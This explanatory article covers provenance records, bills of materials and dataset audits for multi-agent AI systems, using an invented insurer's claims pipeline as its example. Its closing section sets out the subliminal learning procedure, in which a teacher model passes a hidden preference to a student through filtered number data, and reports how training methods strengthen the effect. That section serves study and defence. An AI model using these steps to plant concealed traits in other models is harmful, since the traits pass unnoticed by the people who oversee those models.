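# Tracing data and model lineage across multi-agent AI systems: provenance records, supply-chain ledgers and their limits

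## What a multi-agent system is made of, and what it means to trace it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as which document to open, which database to query, or what to send to whom. In a multi-agent system, several agents pass tasks and results to one another, and different organisations may run them. Tracing such a system means reconstructing where its parts came from and how they produced a particular result. The provenance of anything in the system is where it came from and what people or programs have done to it since, as far as the evidence shows. Lineage is the part of provenance that concerns ancestry, such as the base model and the data behind an adapted model.

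Software engineers have kept records of this sort for years, and standards exist for them. According to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), a proposal for describing agent systems, those standards mostly cover software packages, build processes and datasets, but an agent system's behaviour also depends on its prompts, models, tools and policies. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security risks, notes that models, tools, search indexes and prompt templates may come from separate providers, each with its own update schedule, and that a malicious upstream update can change how an agent behaves.

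### An insurer's claims system

The insurer Allianz launched a multi-agent system in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes a system of seven agents. A planner starts the process, another agent monitors data security, and others check the customer's cover, the weather and signs of fraud, and calculate the payout. An audit agent then summarises everything for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The whole process takes place within five minutes of the customer filing the claim. In January 2026 Allianz announced that it was building more claims agents with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, along with systems to log every decision, its rationale and its data sources.

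An invented British home insurer, for example, has a system that draws on several outside companies. An orchestrating agent receives each claim, assigns the work and drafts the decision for an employee to approve. It runs on a hosted proprietary model, so the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) stay on the model company's servers, and the insurer sends text and gets text back. A document-reading agent extracts dates and amounts from scanned invoices. Its model started as an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A contractor then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a set of scanned invoices that the contractor had bought. A search index finds the relevant policy clauses. A tool server, a program offering functions that agents can call, looks up customers' policies and prepares payments. A fraud-scoring agent at another company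 receives the details of a claim and returns a score out of 100 with a short reason.

| Component | Who made it | Who can change it | What the insurer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrating agent's prompt and code | Insurer | Insurer | Everything |
| Hosted model | Model company | Model company | Text in, text out, a version name |
| Document-reading model | A laboratory, then the contractor | Insurer, which holds the file | The weights, but not the training data unless the makers disclose it |
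| Search index | Insurer | Insurer, which rebuilds it nightly | Everything |
| Tool server | Software supplier | Supplier, through updates | Its functions and logs |
| Fraud-scoring agent | Fraud company | Fraud company | The score and the reason |

A component is any part with its own origin, so the list could be much longer. The contractor's invoice set is a component, and so is every software package the agents run on. The last column is what matters for tracing, because the insurer answers to its customers for the whole system but can inspect perhaps half of it.

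### How a component was made, and how an answer was produced

Suppose a customer's pipe bursts. Her policy began on 15 March 2026, a plumber repaired the pipe on 3 April, and his invoice is dated 03/04/2026. The document-reading agent reads the month first and records the date as 4 March. The repair now appears to predate the policy, so the fraud-detection company's agent returns a score of 88. The orchestrating agent drafts a refusal, an employee approves it, and the customer complains.

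Run-time lineage is the history of one answer. In this case, we trace the refusal back to the score, the score to the wrong date, and the date to the scan. This shows where the error occurred but not why. To explain it, we need the build-time lineage of the document-reading model, the history of how it was built, which shows that most of the invoices the contractor bought were American. That history was complete weeks before the customer filed anything, and it is the same for every claim the model has read.

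*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) separates an agent's build-time history from its run-time history. The paper is a design argument from a company that builds control software for agents, and it reports no measured outcomes, but its reasoning is sound without them. A control system can identify an agent correctly, authorise each of its actions and record them all faithfully, while the agent runs on a software dependency that an attacker replaced the day before. The run-time records are then accurate records of a compromised agent. Build-time knowledge is also incomplete, because inspecting an agent's code can limit what the agent is able to do, but the model chooses the action and fills in its details only at the moment of the call.

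The two histories join at the exact version of a component that was in use when the system produced the answer. Linking them therefore depends on how precisely the run-time record identifies that version. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) presents a recording system for scientific work and applies it to a metal 3D-printing process, in which a language model's decision about one layer feeds into its decision about the next. For each call to the model, the system stores the prompt, the response and the model's name, provider and settings. An outside user can hardly identify a hosted model more precisely than this, and its maker may alter the model while keeping the name. The insurer can identify its document-reading model exactly because it holds the model's file. If it records only "invoice reader" and the contractor delivered three versions that spring, nobody can tell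 later which training data to examine.

### A common vocabulary: W3C PROV

To join the histories they have recorded, different companies need to describe them in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for describing such histories, in April 2013. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines its three core types. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a scan, a model file or a fraud score. An activity happens over a period of time and uses entities, generates them, or both. An agent, in PROV's sense, is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity.

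PROV's term "agent" is easily confused with "AI agent". A PROV agent may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, so the insurer and the plumber are both agents, and an AI agent can be one too. Souza and colleagues define an AI agent as a subtype of PROV agent. "Responsible party" is a safer phrase for the PROV idea. One party can act on behalf of another, and the party it acts for keeps some of the responsibility for the outcome.

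The "fixed aspects" in the definition of an entity matter for anything that changes. The insurer rebuilds its search index every night, so the index of 9 April and the index of 10 April are two entities, and a useful record names the right one. In these terms the refusal is a small graph:

- Deciding generated the refusal. It used the invoice data, the policy's start date, a policy clause, the fraud score and the hosted model. The orchestrating agent was responsible, on behalf of the insurer.
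- Scoring generated the fraud score. It used the invoice data and the policy's start date. The fraud company was responsible, and whatever else this step used is missing from the insurer's graph.
- Looking up the policy generated the start date. It used the customer database and the supplier's tool server.
- Searching generated the policy clause. It used the index of 9 April.
- Reading generated the invoice data. It used the scan and the fine-tuned model. The document-reading agent was responsible, on behalf of the insurer.
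- Fine-tuning generated the fine-tuned model. It used the laboratory's open-weight model and the bought invoices. The contractor was responsible.

By convention, the arrows in a PROV graph point back in time, so a reader starts at the refusal and follows them through the invoice data and the fine-tuned model to the bought invoices. The two histories join at the fine-tuned model, which the fine-tuning step generated in February and the reading step used in April.

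No single company could write that whole graph. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar case, in which a blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart and follows records from the newspaper, the company that drew the chart and the government agency that supplied the data. PROV lets each author put its statements in a named bundle, which has its own provenance. The fraud company could supply a bundle to fill the gap around its score, and a reader would still see who wrote it.

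The PROV specification also warns that an activity can use one thing and generate another without the second being derived from the first. For example, a painter may mix a colour and never put it on the canvas. Similarly, the deciding step used a policy clause that may have made no difference to the refusal. PROV has a separate relation, derivation, for cases of real influence, but it does not specify how to establish that influence.

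### Hash, signature and attestation

So far the graph consists of assertions. Three cryptographic tools tie assertions to particular files and to particular parties.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a hash function as one whose output has a fixed length and for which nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. Two files with the same hash are therefore, for practical purposes, identical bit for bit. The insurer can remove the "invoice reader" ambiguity by naming each model version by its hash. Hashes also help with confidential material, because a software library such as *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) can store a source document's hash instead of the document. The record then identifies the exact bytes behind a decision without holding a copy of a customer's papers.

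A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature guarantees that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this data and that nobody has changed it since. The recipient can also use the signature to show a third party who signed, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, which is useful when two companies are in dispute. These guarantees hold only while the underlying mathematics remains secure. In December 2026 Britain's cyber security agency confirmed a new discovery affecting algorithms in current use but declined to name them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*), so it is not public whether signature schemes are among them. US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin,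 2026, *Feds*).

A bare signature on a model file doesn't show whether the contractor meant, for example, "we made this" or "we tested this and it is fit for use". An attestation makes the claim explicit. SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, describes it as an authenticated statement that identifies its subject, usually by hash, and gives information about it. The contractor could sign a statement that the file with a certain hash came from fine-tuning a certain base model on a certain set of invoices. An attestation guarantees that its issuer, the party that signed it, made this statement about this file, but whether the statement is true depends on the issuer. SLSA distinguishes its term from "remote attestation", in which hardware reports on the code it is running. A wider sense of the term suits AI systems, where the issuer can be a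 person, a service or a hardware device.

### Four questions

When the customer complains, the insurer's engineers, its lawyers and perhaps a regulator will turn to the records. They are likely to ask four things:

1. Is this the same file?
2. Who vouches for it?
3. What was it made from?
4. Did it cause this result?

An engineer can easily check whether the model on the server today is the one that read the invoice in April by hashing the model file and comparing the result with the hash in the April record. This method fails for the hosted model and the fraud-scoring agent because the insurer has no file to hash.

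To learn who vouches for the model, the insurer needs a signature and some reason to believe that the signing key belongs to the contractor. A matching hash doesn't show who vouches for a file, because every file has a hash, even an anonymous one from the internet.

To learn what the model was made from, the insurer needs statements from the parties that made it, because a hash or a signature on the file does not contain that information. The insurer starts with the contractor's attestation about the fine-tuning, then moves to the laboratory's records about the base model, and continues back until it reaches a party that kept no records or will not share them. A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of components and their sources, gathers such statements in one place.

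Causation is harder, because it turns on something that did not happen. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ₋ₚ]

Here ω is the harm, τ is the actual course of events, and τ₋ₚ is the same course with party p's relevant decisions removed or neutralised and the rest held fixed where that makes sense. Suppose the insurer replays the claim a hundred times under each condition. With nothing changed, the system refuses it 95 times. With a neutral fraud score instead of 88, it still refuses 80 times, because the orchestrating agent can still detect that the date precedes the policy. With the correct date, it refuses 5 times. The fraud score's contribution is then 0.15 and the misreading's is 0.90. These add up to more than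 one because the wrong date also raised the fraud score, so κ is not a share of the blame. κ also doesn't identify who is responsible for the misreading. Hu and colleagues assign each component to the party that developed, deployed or maintained it, but the laboratory, the contractor and the insurer all fit that description for the document-reading model.

Hu and colleagues call κ a theoretical anchor, which investigators can approximate from execution traces, replays and controlled removals but never observe directly. For a replay, the insurer would need the fraud company's cooperation and a hosted model that had not changed since April, and it may get neither.

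Explaining what caused the refusal doesn't settle the customer's complaint that it was wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, separates what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In this case, the misread date influenced the refusal but was not a valid reason for it, because the customer's plumber came on 3 April.

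## Listing the components: bills of materials for AI

The insurer can ask where a component came from only if it knows it has the component. The disclosure of Log4Shell, a flaw in a common logging library, in December 2021 showed how hard it can be to know this. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that more than 10 million software projects contained the library as a hidden dependency. A company could be exposed without choosing the library, because a product it had bought used a package that used the library.

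A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component in a product, with its version, licence and dependencies. A company with an SBOM for every product can search them for a flawed library instead of examining each product. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers parts that ordinary software lacks, such as models and the models they were derived from, datasets, training settings and prompt templates. An SBOM for the insurer's document-reading agent would list the library that opens the scans, but not the American invoices that led to the misread date.

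### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most work on AIBOMs builds on one of two SBOM formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. SPDX dates from 2011 and grew out of the need to track software licences. The OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help companies find vulnerable components. CycloneDX gained fields for AI in 2023, and SPDX did in 2024. Version 1.7 of CycloneDX is an international standard, Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX 3.0.1 came out in December 2024. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 for testing in January and warned that features could still change.

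| What to record | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with name, version, publisher and hashes | An `AIPackage`, with name, version and download location |
| Design and performance | A model card inside the component: task, architecture, test results, limitations | Fields for domain, training settings, metrics and energy use |
| Base model | A `pedigree` entry that lists ancestors | A relationship to another package |
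| Datasets | Entries in the model card, written out there or pointing to separate `data` components | A separate dataset element, with fields for sources, collection, processing and availability |
| Software dependencies | Components plus a list of which needs which | Packages joined by relationships |
| Training process | A `formulation` entry: hardware, software, tasks and their order | A description of the training data and method |

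CycloneDX and SPDX differ most in how they connect information. CycloneDX puts most facts about a model inside the model's own entry. SPDX keeps separate elements and joins them by typed relationships, so even a model's licence is recorded as a link to a licence element. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the result as a knowledge graph. The 3.1 candidate raises the number of relationship types from 59 to 76. A graph suits lineage better because one dataset may feed many models, though CycloneDX can come close by giving each dataset its own component.

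Neither format requires lineage information. SPDX's *AI*, the specification page for its AI profile, requires only that each model have exactly one declared licence, stated by its maker, and one concluded licence, determined by the bill's author, so a bill with nothing about training data still conforms. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording every model's ancestors, but its own example of a fine-tuned Llama model names the ancestor without giving a version, so a reader could find the right family of files without knowing which file was used.

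In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner organisations expanded the common minimum for SBOMs from seven fields to 17, adding hashes and signatures, and applied it to AI systems. The guidance creates no legal duty, and TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out that it gives no way to check whether a component has been left out.

### A bill for the document-reading agent

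In CycloneDX 1.7, a short AIBOM for the insurer's document-reading agent could look like this, with shortened hashes:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "agent",
      "name": "document-reading-agent",
      "version": "2026-04-01"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
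      "bom-ref": "model",
      "name": "invoice-reader",
      "version": "2026-02",
      "publisher": "Contractor",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e41a" }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "open-weight-base",
          "publisher": "Laboratory"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": { "datasets": [{ "ref": "invoices" }] }
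      }
    },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "invoices", "name": "scanned-invoices" },
    {
      "type": "file",
      "bom-ref": "prompt",
      "name": "extraction-prompt.txt",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "07bd...5c93" }]
    },
    {
      "type": "library",
      "bom-ref": "scan-library",
      "name": "scan-opener",
      "version": "4.2.1"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
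    { "ref": "agent", "dependsOn": ["model", "prompt", "scan-library"] }
  ]
}
```

Each `bom-ref` is a label that other entries in the file can point to. An engineer investigating the misread date would start at the agent, follow the dependency to the February model, and find the base model and the set of scanned invoices listed there.

The bill lists the invoices but doesn't record that most of them are American, and it contains nothing about the data used to train the laboratory's base model. The insurer can write the entries for the agent, the prompt and the library from its own files, but it has to rely on the contractor for the ancestor and the dataset. CycloneDX also lets an author mark a list of parts as "complete", a claim the insurer would have no way to support in this case.

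### Prompts, tools, memory and remote agents

The document-reading agent's components are easy to list because the insurer holds its model and the agent does one job. The orchestrating agent also depends on a tool server, a search index, a hosted model and another company's agent.

Existing formats handle prompts fairly well. OWASP's guide recommends listing prompt templates as components, although its example records only the name of a standard chat format, not the instructions a developer writes for an agent. The guide has no section on tools, memory or agents, but a company can still list a tool server or remote agent as a service and a memory store as data. These entries record little. The entry for the fraud-scoring agent would name the fraud company and perhaps an address, but not the model that produced the score of 88. A memory store changes with every claim, so its name does little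 to identify its contents unless the insurer also hashes a copy at a known time.

SPDX 3.1 should help with the remote components. Its release candidate adds a profile for services, which covers subscription terms, deployment settings and security monitoring, because package lists do not capture the risks of cloud systems. Bennet's slides include AI agent security use cases on the roadmap for the second release candidate.

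A harder problem is that the orchestrating agent's model chooses which of the tool server's functions to call as it works on each claim. Suppose the supplier's Tuesday update adds a function that converts foreign currency by querying another company. The agent may use it on Wednesday, and the bill that the insurer wrote at release then omits both the function and the company. Rewriting the bill every night would fix that omission, but the bill would still list only what the agent could have used. If the server offers twelve functions and the agent called two of them for the burst pipe, the bill lists all twelve without showing which two it called.

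Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, try to close this gap by generating the bill during the run. Their system, an extension of CycloneDX 1.5, captures the model's state before loading, during execution and afterwards, intercepts software that the program loads during the run, and ties the bill to hashes of the outputs. They tested it in a simulated secure research environment, on an analysis that predicts cancer outcomes, and report 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity". This result is encouraging for analyses that follow the same steps each time, but the agents in the test were scripts with fixed logic, so it is weak evidence about agents that choose their own steps.

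OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* scheduled CycloneDX 2.0 for autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. The new version separates an agent's declared behaviour from its observed behaviour. Declared behaviour covers what the agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve. A list of permitted tools stays useful longer than an inventory because the insurer can enforce it. The new currency function is not on the list, so the control software blocks the call. The list offers no protection if the supplier changes what a permitted function does but keeps its name. The record of observed behaviour can come from the agent itself, for a test suite or an outside assessor to check, and it covers only what the agent has done so far.

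### Signed bills

A bill of materials is an ordinary text file, and anyone who can edit it can delete a component they want to hide. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Trusted AI Bill of Materials" in which every part has its own signed and hashed record. Another record groups the datasets used together. The training system's record points to that group and to the training code, the weights' record points to the training system, and the deployed system's record points to the weights and the code that runs them. If someone alters a dataset after training, its hash no longer matches the one on record. A company can also follow the links in the other direction to find every model made with a flawed training library.

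TAIBOM's main addition to SPDX and CycloneDX is a signature at every step. Safronov and colleagues present TAIBOM as an advance on both formats, which they say treat datasets as generic files and don't describe the training workflow. The current versions are more capable than that. SPDX 3 has a profile for datasets, maintained by the SPDX AI Working Group, and CycloneDX 1.7 can describe a training workflow task by task.

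The paper acknowledges that "trusted" does not mean "secure", since its signing scheme assumes honest dataset providers and signing authorities. If a contractor signs a set of invoices that someone has already tampered with, every later check will pass. The paper also acknowledges that there is no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures when a component turns out to be bad. For very large datasets, it suggests signing only samples, which would miss changes elsewhere in the data.

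The training platform can also produce the bill of materials. AIBoMGen, one of the tools that Erfan, Ryan and Rahman review in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), generates and signs an AIBOM during training, so nobody has to reconstruct the details later.

### How much public bills contain

Few models come with such a bill, so a company that downloads a model usually has to generate one from what the publisher has posted. In July 2026, Erfan and colleagues measured how much information these generated bills contain. They collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each model, they ran OWASP's AIBOM generator, which reads the model's page and files, writes a CycloneDX bill and scores it.

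The score has five categories. Each one earns its weight multiplied by the share of its fields that are present:

Sᵢ = (fields present in category i ÷ total fields in category i) × Wᵢ

Final score = (S₁ + S₂ + S₃ + S₄ + S₅) × P

The penalty factor P reduces the score by 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and by 20% if four or more are missing. It reduces the score by a further 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing.

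| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Mean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the component | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

The mean score is 57.0 out of 100 before penalties and 54.31 after them. Scores lie between 46.6 and 68.7. Only 38,542 models, or 39%, had any dataset declared. Licences were listed for 73%, technical limitations for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%.

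The generator fills in the four required fields for every model: the format's name, its version, the file's serial number and the file's own version. Erfan and colleagues also excluded files that failed a format check. Every bill therefore gets all 20 points for required fields, and these points don't reflect publishers' work. Without them, the average bill scores 46% of the remaining points, before penalties.

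Some of the zeros are also doubtful. None of the 97,940 bills had an entry for ethical considerations, but *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) cites an earlier study of 61,665 model cards that found an ethics section in 16.8% of them. The generator evidently misses information that publishers provide, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules may affect the results. Xu and colleagues describe an OLMo 2 model for which the generator found the technical paper but listed energy use as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for pretraining. They also scored 26 code-writing models for disclosure about ethical sourcing, and the mean rose from 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5 when they read the linked documents as well as the model cards. Following links can introduce errors, though, because some of the documents described a different model or version.

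A completeness score also doesn't measure whether the entries are meaningful or true. Nearly every bill had a description, but only 211 had one with meaningful content. Even OWASP's guide contains errors. One example gives a model a test score of 58.2 with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72, and another gives two different datasets the same name. A program that counts filled fields would accept both. If the insurer's contractor had named its dataset "UK invoices", the bill would have scored as well as an honest one and misled the investigation.

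The published field counts also include none for the base model, so a bill can score well without naming the model's parent, which is needed to trace its ancestry.

### How gaps multiply

Even a fairly good rate of documentation produces few complete histories. The document-reading agent's history has four links: agent to fine-tuned model, fine-tuned model to base model, base model to training set, and training set to sources. If people document each link 70% of the time, independently of the others, they document the whole chain 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. Documenting the whole chain 50% of the time would require a rate of 84% per link, and 90% would require 97%.

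The answer depends on the assumption of independence. If the same 30% of chains lacked all four links, 70% of chains would still be complete. If the gaps fell on different chains, there might be no complete chains. Good documentation does cluster within a single publisher's page. Erfan and colleagues found datasets declared for 65% of models that cited a paper and for 35% of those that did not. But a lineage usually crosses several organisations, and the contractor's diligence has no obvious bearing on the laboratory's.

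One measurement of real chains fits the simple calculation quite well. Jewitt and colleagues, whose results Xu and colleagues cite, followed 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one part with no declared licence. The other 37.7% had a licence declared for every part, which is about the share expected if each of the three parts independently had a 72% chance of declaring one. Datasets are probably declared less often than licences. If the training-set link is recorded 39% of the time, as Erfan and colleagues measured, and the other three links 70% of the time each, the same calculation gives complete records for 13% of four-link chains.

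## Recording where training data came from

A bill of materials may identify a training set by little more than a name. The bill for the insurer's document-reading agent lists "scanned-invoices" but doesn't record who collected the invoices or what happened to them before the contractor bought them. Any step before that purchase could have changed what the model learned.

### From collection to training

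Suppose the company that sold the invoices began with 52,000 scans from American and British businesses. Its software discarded 7,000 that were too blurred to read and 5,000 duplicates, which left 35,000 American invoices and 5,000 British ones. Each invoice then needed a label giving the correct date and amount for the model to learn from. People wrote 28,000 of the labels and a language model wrote the other 12,000. During training, the contractor showed the model each British invoice twice to make up for their small number.

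| Step | What to record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Each scan's source, when and how the seller got it, and on what terms | Nobody can tell whether the seller had a right to it |
| Filtering | The rule or model that chose, its settings, and what it removed | A filter that rejects British layouts goes unnoticed |
| Deduplication | The test for similarity, and the sources of the discarded copies | The copy that remains has the wrong licence attached |
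| Labelling | Who or what wrote each label, and under which instructions | One labeller's mistakes look like everyone's |
| Mixing | How often each group of invoices appears | The set looks 88% American, but the model saw 78% |
| Training | The exact version of the data and of the model | Nobody knows which model learned from which version |

In PROV's terms, each step is an activity that uses one version of the data and generates the next.

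### Committing to a dataset without publishing it

The seller can't publish the invoices, because they contain names and bank details. It could publish one hash of the whole set, but then anyone checking a single invoice would need all 40,000. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. For four documents it looks like this:

h₁ = H(s₁ ‖ d₁), and likewise h₂, h₃ and h₄

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

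root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

Here H is the hash function, d is a document, s is a random number called a salt, and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. The seller publishes only the root. To show that document 3 is in the set, the seller reveals d₃, s₃, h₄ and h₁₂ to the person checking. That person computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The other documents stay private. Invoices follow templates, so without salts an outsider could hash an invoice with every plausible amount until one hash matched.

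The proof grows by one hash each time the dataset doubles. For 40,000 invoices it needs 16 hashes, or 512 bytes, and for a billion documents it needs 30. It shows that the invoice is on the list used to compute the root, but a separate proof is needed to show that the contractor trained on that list.

Ordinary processing breaks the link between one root and the next. Filtering changes the root, although the remaining documents keep their own hashes. Tokenising, which converts text into the numbered pieces that a model reads, changes every hash in the tree, and so does switching to a different tokeniser. Tracing the final root back to the original requires a record of each step's starting and resulting roots, the program's hash, its settings and any random seed. Anyone who holds the data can then rerun the step and check whether it produces the same root. This works for a fixed rule, but a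 language model used as a filter may keep different documents on a second run, so the record must also show which documents it kept.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a manifest that ties together commitments to the data sources, preprocessing, licences and counters for how much of each source a training pass may use. It also points to protocols that certify a dataset's statistical properties without revealing any examples. For the insurer, a certified figure for the share of invoices that were American would have been more useful than proof about any one invoice.

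### What audits of public datasets have found

Public datasets rarely come with records like these. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, audited 44 popular fine-tuning collections containing 1,858 text datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GitHub and Hugging Face specified no licence in more than 70% of cases. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different use category from the author's own licence, often a more permissive one. By going back to papers, code repositories and authors' pages, the auditors cut the share of unspecified licences from 72% to 30%. More than half of the missing licence information therefore existed, but people had lost it when they repackaged the datasets.

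Later audits found much the same. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, cite a count in which 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag, although that figure covers the whole site and not only popular collections. They also traced licences from dataset to application. Permissive licences reached the application in 95.1% of fully licensed chains, while share-alike licences, which require anyone adapting the material to pass on the same terms, did so in 4.7%. Where the dataset had no licence, 88.8% of chains still led to a licensed model. For example, the text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used by 1,656 applications on GitHub, has a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training sets have no licence and three are share-alike.

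A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounts for 89.5% of the cases in which a model gained a licence that its data lacked, so correcting a few famous datasets would help a lot. The study covers only models that declare their training data. Jewitt and colleagues reported that 7.1% of models on Hugging Face do so, while Erfan and colleagues reported a higher figure for more popular models. Nobody knows whether developers who don't declare their training data handle licences better or worse.

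Even a correct licence label may be hard to act on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 2.3% of datasets with permissive labels included both the licence text and a copyright notice, so a user who wants to credit the rights holder often can't tell who that is.

A licence field also doesn't record how someone obtained the data, even though that can lead to large legal costs. Books3, a set of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under a permissive label that its compilers had no right to apply. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a US court held that Anthropic's training on such books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

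### Standards for dataset records

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Pfizer, wrote the first cross-industry standard for recording data provenance. Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, a talk by Lisa Bobbitt of Cisco, lists the standard's eight areas: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. A record also needs basic facts such as a unique identifier, the issuer, the creation date, and where companies process and store the data.

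OASIS, an industry standards body, is turning the Alliance's version 1.0.0 into an open standard through a committee that Bobbitt co-chairs. The committee approved its first draft in May 2026 with six votes, one more than it needed. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened the draft to public comment until 12 June, and the draft could still change. OASIS reports that Hugging Face's model cards also include the Alliance's fields, though the audits suggest that many publishers will leave them empty.

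If the seller had completed the form honestly, the "source" entry would probably have shown the insurer that most of the invoices were American. But the fields describe a dataset as a whole, so one form for 40,000 invoices doesn't show which 12,000 labels a language model wrote. The data-type area does cover how the data was produced, but the seller could truthfully enter "partly AI-generated" there without naming the model.

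### Text written by models

One reason to record which model generated training data is legal. Mahari and colleagues give the example of WizardCoder, a code-writing model whose licence allowed commercial use even though its makers had trained it on OpenAI output that was barred from commercial use.

Another reason is that a model can pass on traits through text that seems to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

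1. The researchers give a "teacher" model a standing instruction, such as to love cats, and ask it to continue short series of numbers.
2. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a "student" on the remaining answers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

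The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for four animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number series from a cat-loving teacher. A student with all its weights open to change named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest version of LoRA, a common, low-compute method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, named it 87% of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA, strongest for medium-sized add-ons. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each size and found that the effect weakens as the add-on grows and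 strengthens with more data. Their account is more convincing, particularly because others have since produced the effect without LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also showed that a test can miss an inherited trait if it uses the wrong system prompt (a standing instruction). Using a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT, they trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9% of the time when the prompt introduced it as Qwen.

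### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect with numbers requires a teacher and student with the same base model. Their theory is easiest to follow in a simplified case. Let θ be the student's starting weights and θ + Δ the teacher's, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On a prompt x, the two models' outputs differ by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is a matrix of how much each output shifts with each weight. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, one step of size η changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

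Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative, so the step never moves the student against the teacher's change, even if the prompt is about numbers and the trait is about cats. The guarantee no longer holds for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

The effect may still occur without the guarantee, though. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They compared each student with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers and counted the runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control did.

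| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
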